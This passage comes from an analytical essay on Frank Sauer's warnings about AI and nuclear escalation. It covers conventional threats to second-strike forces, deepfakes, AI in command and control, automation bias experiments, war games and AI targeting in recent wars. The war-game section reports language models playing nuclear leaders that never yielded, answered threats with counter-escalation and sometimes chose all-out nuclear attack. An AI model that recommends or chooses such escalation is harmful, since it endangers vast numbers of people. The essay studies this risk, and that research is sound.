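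A nuclear power that sees such systems coming may fear for its second-strike capability. In a crisis, it could conclude that it must use its nuclear weapons before it loses them. Its rival might never have planned to attack those weapons, or might have wanted the drones for a conventional war.

Sauer writes that neither Perdix nor Sea Hunter would destabilise the nuclear order by itself, and that experts hotly disputed whether the oceans would become "transparent". But he argues that the perception of a new threat is enough to create distrust. According to the summary of Boulanin's volume, such perceptions could be wrong because much of what an AI system can do depends on software, which outsiders cannot count or measure as they do missiles. A state could therefore adopt a more dangerous nuclear doctrine merely because it believed its retaliation would fail.

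In its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States signalled that it might respond with nuclear weapons to significant non-nuclear attacks, including attacks on its warning and command systems. Russia already held a similar position because it feared American conventional superiority. Either country could therefore regard a drone attack on a radar as grounds for nuclear retaliation.

How much better search technology matters depends on the size of the arsenal. In a simple model, an attacker destroys each of n launchers with probability q, independently of the others. The probability that at least one launcher survives is

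1 − qⁿ.

With q at 90 per cent, a state with ten launchers has a 65 per cent chance of keeping at least one, while a state with a hundred is almost certain to. If better drones raise q to 99 per cent, the chance falls to about 10 per cent for the small force and 63 per cent for the large one. These numbers are invented, and they assume that each launcher's survival is independent of the others, which would be false if a cyberattack disabled them all together. Still, the example illustrates why a small nuclear power might react more strongly than a large one to the same drones.

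SIPRI reaches a similar conclusion without calculations. It expects key parts of the second-strike forces of technologically advanced states to remain survivable in the near term, since an attacker would still have to destroy many hardened and dispersed targets. It gives no indication that submarines have become easier to find. The smaller and less varied forces of India, Pakistan and North Korea may become more vulnerable. At least for the largest nuclear powers, the danger in Sauer's Sea Hunter example therefore remains possible but not established.

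The fear, however, already seems to affect policy. SIPRI thinks China's nuclear build-up is probably partly a response to concern about advanced American conventional weapons, which it expects to become more autonomous. Building more launchers is an obvious answer to an enemy who is getting better at finding them, but it encourages an arms race even if neither country has an autonomous weapon that can actually find a submarine. In the Metis study, Sauer projects that China could have 1,000 to 1,500 warheads by the beginning of the next decade. He expects the United States to want more warheads in response, because it plans to aim more than one at each new Chinese silo.

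The war in Ukraine has made entanglement less hypothetical. SIPRI reports that Ukraine used AI-enabled drones against Russian strategic bomber bases and early-warning radar, and that Russia's 2024 nuclear doctrine names drones among the air attacks that could lead to nuclear use. Russia has not responded with nuclear weapons. The attacks support Sauer's claim that conventional weapons can now reach nuclear forces, but they do not confirm that such attacks lead to nuclear escalation. Russia could also lose some bombers and still be able to retaliate.

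Sauer returned to entanglement in the Metis study, as the third of three trends. For a long time, he writes, only nuclear weapons could threaten other nuclear weapons, but military planners now consider precision missiles, hypersonic cruise missiles and unmanned systems for strikes of strategic importance. He also mentions a discussion about whether conventional weapons might deter a limited use of nuclear weapons, which the 2019 chapter lacks. If so, a state could respond to a small nuclear attack without using nuclear weapons itself. But the same weapons would still frighten an opponent who thought they were meant for a first strike.

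More capable AI does not weaken this part of Sauer's case. A swarm that reliably finds missile launchers is a much greater threat to a second strike than one that mistakes lorries for them. Progress in AI could therefore reduce accidents while making nuclear forces easier to attack, so his warnings about poor technology and about entanglement are partly independent. However, Horowitz points out that hypersonic weapons could create similar pressure by speeding up war, so limits on autonomy alone would not remove it.

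### Deepfakes

Sauer then turned to deepfakes, realistic but false images and videos made with machine learning. He worried particularly about fake video generated in real time. At a time when the American president communicated mainly through Twitter and North Korea had nuclear weapons, Sauer thought a convincing forgery could cause misperception and unintended escalation. Terrorists or other non-state groups could make one too.

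Sauer does not explain how a forgery would get past a government's own intelligence. Radar would show no missiles if a fake video had a president announcing an attack. But the video could make an attack seem more likely, and an officer who would dismiss a false alarm on a quiet day might then take it as confirmation. A forgery could also put public pressure on a government before its experts had finished checking. Shahar Avin and S. M. Amadae, who also wrote for Boulanin's volume, think fake videos may be most powerful where they reinforce what an audience already believes. Deepfakes have since become much easier to make, so Sauer was right about the technology, but he offers no case in which one affected a nuclear decision.

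### AI inside nuclear command and control

Apart from the launch decision and the Petrov case, Sauer says very little about AI inside nuclear command and control. Most of his fellow contributors' concerns are about the many uses of AI that stop short of launching missiles. Jean-Marc Rickli, for example, considers an automated launch unlikely but thinks incorrect information from an algorithm is far more likely to cause an escalation.

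Avin and Amadae examine how an attacker could use AI against command systems, even those that contain no AI. In their scenario, country A first sorts through procurement and budget records to learn which hardware and software country B has installed. It then automatically searches the code for flaws and attacks through other people's computers, disguising the traffic as normal. Spies and hackers could already do all this, but AI lowers the cost and makes the attack harder to trace. If country B cannot tell whether its systems still work, it could issue reckless threats because it overestimates them, or strike early because it fears they have failed.

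For nuclear decision procedures, command systems and sensors, Avin and Amadae recommend "no autonomy; no ML [machine learning]". They would permit machine learning for some supporting jobs, such as monitoring networks for intruders. They think conventional sensors that also serve nuclear forces should follow the nuclear rules. They also doubt that a threat of nuclear retaliation can deter cyberattacks, because a victim may blame the wrong country.

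Governments have not followed this advice. According to the Federation of American Scientists, AI is already part of some components of nuclear command and control. Participants in its roundtable identified eight kinds of actual or possible use in nuclear systems, from predicting when equipment needs maintenance to advising the president. They considered AI much less risky in research than in decision support. The organisation proposes that the United States keep launch authority away from AI, test the people and the software together, and require a new review before a support tool is used for a more sensitive task.

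American policy already keeps humans involved. In *On the Precipice*, Hays (2026) quotes a US defence law for 2025, under which AI should not compromise the principle of "requiring positive human actions" when carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. He also quotes General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, who told the Senate in 2025 that a human would remain "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing such decisions. Cotton also told the Senate that his command would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making".

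Whether acceleration is good depends on what gets faster. If leaders have 15 minutes to decide and AI cuts the analysis of an alarm from five minutes to one, they gain four minutes to think or telephone the other side. Horowitz mentions this benefit in his 2019 chapter. But if officials expect an answer as soon as the analysis is ready, the extra time disappears. Roundtable participants warned the Federation of American Scientists about this loss of "decision latency", since slow human channels can help calm a crisis. SIPRI likewise thinks AI raises the risk more by undermining the conditions in which people can use their judgment than by removing people. Sauer was probably right about who would make the final decision, but he says too little in his chapter about what that person would know and how long they would have.

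### No-first-use, lower alert levels and human control

Sauer recommends no-first-use doctrines and lower alert levels, both of which are much older than machine learning. Under a no-first-use doctrine, a state promises to use nuclear weapons only in reply to a nuclear attack. Lowering the alert level, for instance by storing warheads away from missiles, makes weapons take longer to launch. Both measures would give leaders time to examine a warning more closely.

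Some states already accept such arrangements. SIPRI notes that China and India have no-first-use policies and typically store their warheads separately in peacetime, while Russia and the United States keep some forces ready to launch within minutes. SIPRI also suggests requiring several people to authorise nuclear use at critical points, whereas in the United States, Russia and France the leader alone can authorise it.

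These remedies suit the Petrov case better than they suit entanglement. A state that fears drones will find its launchers has a reason to keep those launchers ready to fire, and warheads in storage may be easier to destroy than missiles on patrol. No-first-use would also require a state not to respond with nuclear weapons to a conventional attack on its submarines. Avin and Amadae address this danger more directly, at least for cyberattacks, by proposing that states refrain from operations against each other's nuclear systems. An agreement not to attack submarines and launchers would go further, but in 2017 Altmann and Sauer doubted that the leading powers would exclude nuclear weapons as targets.

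Nuclear arms control has meanwhile weakened. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026, according to AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026). At a summit in Shenzhen that November, Trump, Xi and Putin promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they set no timetable and announced no arms-control talks.

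The United States and China have made more progress on human control, at least in words. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. That commitment addresses the danger that Sauer thought least likely. In September 2026 Donald Trump and Xi agreed to set up an AI safety channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. In November they went beyond nuclear weapons. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying they had agreed that no major military operation should begin "without a human being involved".

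The wider scope brings the agreement closer to Sauer's concern about conventional war. But *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how the agreement will work. Bessent's description of it contains no limit on speed or targets. An officer could order autonomous ships to follow another country's missile submarines and still comply, because a human had given the order.

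## Experiments, war games and recent wars: do people and machines behave as Sauer fears?

Requiring a human to give the order achieves little if that person accepts whatever a computer recommends. Specialists call this over-reliance on machines "automation bias". Sauer did not use the term in his 2019 SIPRI chapter, although Horowitz raised the problem in the same volume. Sauer came closer to it in his interview with International Reports, a journal of the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, where he called image-recognition systems "competent, but not intelligent". Such systems may recognise cats in photos more reliably than a person does, so an operator who has only seen one succeed would have little reason to expect it to fail on unfamiliar inputs.

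### Centaurs and minotaurs

Sauer named automation bias in Metis' *Artificial intelligence in the armed forces* (2024), which he wrote with Julian Werner. They take an imagined infantry operation through the observe–orient–decide–act loop, a common military model of how a force responds to a situation. Software helps the soldiers observe by combining data from drones, radios, helmet cameras and satellites. It helps them orient themselves by building three-dimensional models of streets and ranking possible targets. A human commander decides, though the software can simulate each option and test the plan against known constraints. The software then drafts the orders so that the units can act sooner.

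Armed forces want AI mainly to get through this loop faster. Sauer and Werner warn that militaries could get the mix of human and machine wrong, and they explain how with two creatures from Greek myth. The centaur, with a human head on a horse's body, stands for a team in which the human directs the machine. A drone might help to find a target, for example, but someone who knows the situation examines the target and decides whether to attack. The minotaur has a bull's head on a human body and stands for a team in which the machine directs the human. Sauer and Werner imagine a system that presents targets so quickly that its operator eventually trusts it blindly and approves one every minute or every second. The operator is still formally responsible but no longer understands what each strike is for.

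An army could gradually move from one arrangement to the other without changing its software or rules. Suppose ten officers each spend ten hours a day checking proposed targets. If the system proposes 500 targets a day, an officer can spend 12 minutes on each. If it proposes 5,000, an officer has just over one minute for each, though a human still approves every strike.

Sauer and Werner want operators to understand the system well enough to predict its effects, and to be able to step in at any time. They don't think this requires remote control of every weapon. They doubt that anyone can work out how to achieve it at a desk or in "the umpteenth panel discussion", so they urge the Bundeswehr, the German armed forces, to experiment. Exercises would show which tools soldiers accept and how to train soldiers against automation bias. Surveys over ten years have repeatedly found members of the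 US armed forces more sceptical about autonomy in weapons than the public, which suggests that soldiers may be less gullible than one might expect.

The study does not cover missile warning, so applying the minotaur idea to a nuclear crisis is the reader's own inference. The pressure the study describes could plausibly arise there too. Klaus, in *Transcending weapon systems*, expects fast decision aids to set a pace that a command staff feels obliged to keep. An officer who wants to stop and check a result may face impatient colleagues, and planners may lose skills they no longer practise. Like Sauer and Werner, Klaus offers an argument but no measurements.

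### The West Point experiment

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries. They tested the cadets in May 2025. The public sample came from a 2022 survey and included only people aged 25 or under who had attended university.

Participants used the shape of the wings and tail to judge whether aircraft belonged to their own country or to an adversary. After five practice images, they had ten test images, with 10 or 7 seconds for each and some features partly or wholly hidden. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether the adviser had "undergone extensive testing" or was still in training.

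Kahn and colleagues defined automation bias as switching to a wrong answer on the AI's advice. They looked only at the easier images, where a careful participant could see the right answer. When the AI was wrong, members of the public had an estimated 18.2 per cent chance of following it, and cadets 8.3 per cent. These estimates adjust for age, sex, practice scores, knowledge of AI and trust in it. The gap is statistically significant, but it is based on only 20 such errors by cadets and 143 by the public.

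The cadets also changed their answers more often when the adviser was well tested (8.5 per cent of rounds) than when it was not (4.6 per cent), while the public hardly distinguished between the two. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made little difference to either group.

The result fits the view that military training helps people to use AI sensibly, though there are other explanations. The cadets were not assigned to West Point at random, and they knew more about AI to begin with. They were also much better at the task, identifying 77 per cent of the aircraft correctly in practice, compared with 52 per cent for the public, which is barely better than chance. People who are guessing have good reason to take advice, and a statistical adjustment may not completely remove the effect of this difference in skill.

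The experiment also measured algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is right. The rate was 45.1 per cent for the public and 44.4 per cent for the cadets, and Kahn and colleagues conclude that people were far more likely to dismiss good advice than to accept bad advice. These figures probably overstate the aversion. They are based on about as many rounds as there were easy rounds with AI advice, so they seem to include people who had already answered correctly and had no reason to switch. Kahn and colleagues concede that their measure cannot separate distrust from confidence in one's first answer.

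Distrust of computers can kill people. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had identified the aircraft correctly, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output. In the Patriot incidents that Leys describes, by contrast, the operators trusted their system too much. Telling officers to be more suspicious of computers would have helped the Patriot operators but not the Vincennes crew.

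An officer judging a missile warning would have a harder task than the cadets. The cadets could check the AI's answer against a picture, but the officer would have only sensor readings, perhaps already interpreted by an AI. The rounds with a completely hidden feature were closer to the officer's situation, but the researchers left them out of the analysis because participants had no way to verify the advice.

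The AI in the experiment was also wrong about half the time, whereas a warning system is right almost every day because it correctly reports that nobody is attacking. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with erratic ones. Better software could therefore make its rare false alarms harder to recognise. An officer who gave more weight to a well-tested system, as the cadets did, might also be reassured by tests that had never included a real nuclear attack.

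The cadets also had little at stake, since they were taking a survey with a median length of 12 minutes for a tiny amount of course credit. The study gives some reason to think that preparation can reduce over-reliance, but the 8.3 per cent figure is not an estimate of the chance that an officer would believe a false alarm. The study also covers only people who act on bad advice, not those who miss a danger because the machine has failed to report it.

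In *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, Kahn (2025) agrees with Sauer that putting a person in front of a machine is no protection in itself, and she lists inadvertent escalation among the risks of automation bias. But she describes a case in which human control makes things worse. During catapult launches from aircraft carriers, pilots of the F/A-18 fighter keep their hands off the stick because the flight computer does better without them. The navy has watched a great many launches and so can trust that computer, but there is no comparable record for nuclear early warning.

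### War games with imaginary machines and real ones

A war game adds an opponent who reacts. The one closest to Sauer's concern about speed appears in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation. Players fought a future conflict in East Asia with autonomous systems and could choose how much freedom to give them. Some used that choice to signal resolve. The speed of the systems led to inadvertent escalation, much as Altmann and Sauer had predicted three years earlier. However, Wong and colleagues called their work exploratory, and the weapons were imaginary, so the outcome depended on what people assumed the machines would do. The game is evidence that specialists find this kind of escalation believable.

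More recent games use real AI, though in a role that Sauer did not expect. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, play the leaders of two rival nuclear superpowers. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

In every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which could differ. Both sides moved at the same time. They picked from 30 options, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war, which the game described in words without numbers. Occasionally the game replaced a model's choice with a more violent one and told only that model that this was an accident.

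No model ever gave in or withdrew, even under acute pressure; at most, models reduced the level of violence. Threats more often provoked counter-escalation than compliance, and when both sides were highly credible the conflict sped up. All-out nuclear attacks were rare but did occur, and Payne concludes that the nuclear taboo did not restrain the models.

Leaders in Sauer's historical cases were far more cautious than the models. Payne's games cannot establish whether the models escalated because they could not be afraid, which would support the link drawn earlier between Atomic Anxiety and machines. No people played under the same rules for comparison, and every game ended with a winner, which may have encouraged the models to fight on. The models had also learned from human writing, including a great deal about the horror of nuclear war, but this was not enough to make them back down.

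Deadlines sharply changed how often each model won. Claude won all its games without a deadline but only a third of those with one, while GPT-5.2 won none without a deadline and 75 per cent with one. One model seemed passive until a deadline left it close to defeat, and then became willing to launch a strategic nuclear attack. This resembles the fear of having to use weapons or lose them. But the games do not show how haste affects judgment, because the models went through the same stages of reasoning with or without a deadline.

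The models' answers look less escalatory in a much larger test. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, half of them on escalation. Each model had to choose one of a few fixed options to recommend to a real country. The researchers varied the country and the wording and asked every question five times, collecting about 380,000 answers.

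In the escalation scenarios, the models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 8 to 23 per cent of answers, depending on the model, and nearly all of these were threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended use most often, in 1.9 per cent of its answers, but it was also the most likely to recommend no escalation.

Repetition may explain part of the contrast with Payne. A player with an independent 1.9 per cent chance of using a nuclear weapon at each decision would use one at least once in about 26 per cent of games lasting 16 turns, roughly the average length of Payne's games. Decisions in a real exchange would not be independent, because each side would react to the other's last attack. Still, a model that looks restrained when asked a single question could be dangerous over a long crisis.

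The models' advice also varied from one attempt to the next, and all five answers agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. That figure is compatible with fairly consistent advice, since a model that gave its most common answer 85 per cent of the time would produce five matching answers about 44 per cent of the time. But an official who asked only once would see one answer and a short rationale, with no sign that asking again might produce a different answer. Seven of the eight models recommended nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. Three models recommended them more often when the researchers added sentences saying that the state's survival was in danger and mentioning a nuclear strike as a possible response. Jensen and colleagues note that different advice for different countries may be strategically sensible, and their test has no correct answers to judge the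 advice against.

Neither study includes a person who reads the model's advice and then decides. The West Point experiment does, but it doesn't involve a crisis. The obvious next test would give trained officers an AI adviser that is usually right, put them under real time pressure, and let an opponent respond. This would come close to the experimentation Sauer and Werner asked for.

### Decision aids in Ukraine and Iran

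Armed forces have begun to use AI decision aids in combat. The Maven Smart System, the successor to Project Maven, combines many kinds of data to help identify targets. Kahn and colleagues report that an American corps using it needed twenty people to match a targeting cell of more than two thousand people in the Iraq War. In the 2026 war against Iran, US commanders reportedly received in minutes information that used to take hours or days, and the United States attacked thousands of targets in a short time.

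This bears out Sauer's expectation that AI would speed up the targeting cycle. In May 2026 Sauer published an article whose title translates as "War has gotten faster and deadlier". A longer article, in *Zeitschrift für Politik* 73, issue 2 (2026), compares the destruction weapons cause with the risk to their users. According to its abstract, humanity has pushed the relationship between the two to both its maximum and its minimum. Presumably nuclear weapons are at one end, since using them may invite one's own destruction, and remotely operated weapons are at the other.

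Faster targeting can make a war deadlier even if each strike becomes more accurate, as Trösch (2026) argues about Maven in *KI-Kriegsführung*. If an army halves the number of bystanders it kills per strike but carries out three times as many strikes, it kills 50 percent more bystanders in total. This is a serious humanitarian objection, but it isn't evidence that speed makes a nuclear crisis more likely.

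In Ukraine, the Delta, GisArta and Kropyva systems combine battlefield data and recommend actions. Russia has gone further with its Lancet attack drone. A software update gave the drone automatic target selection, so jamming cannot stop it as it nears its target. Sauer and Werner write that NATO forces would never have considered the Lancet fit for service, and they suspect the same is true of similar Ukrainian software. Judging by the Lancet, a country at war may settle for a weapon that works often enough, despite the caution Horowitz expects of armed forces. Blätter's *Automatisierter Krieg* (2026) also describes armed forces handing over target selection while hardly anyone discusses the legal and ethical questions.

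The best-known candidate for a real minotaur is Lavender, an Israeli system that generated lists of suspected combatants in Gaza. According to early reports, operators approved strikes within seconds. Kahn and colleagues think this account was probably wrong, and that the system's use reflected the level of confidence that Israeli commanders had chosen to accept. If they are right, better training for operators would not have changed much, because a commander can build over-reliance into the rules, and even an officer with no automation bias would then follow them.

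None of these accounts attributes an escalation in Ukraine or Iran to machine speed or to blind trust in software. Governments chose to start both wars, and Ukraine attacked Russian bombers and early-warning radar deliberately. But neither war is a good test of the danger that most concerned Altmann and Sauer, because Ukraine and Iran have no nuclear weapons and American commanders in the Iran war did not face an opponent whose targeting was as automated as their own. A near miss might also stay secret for years, as some of the Cold War's false alarms did.
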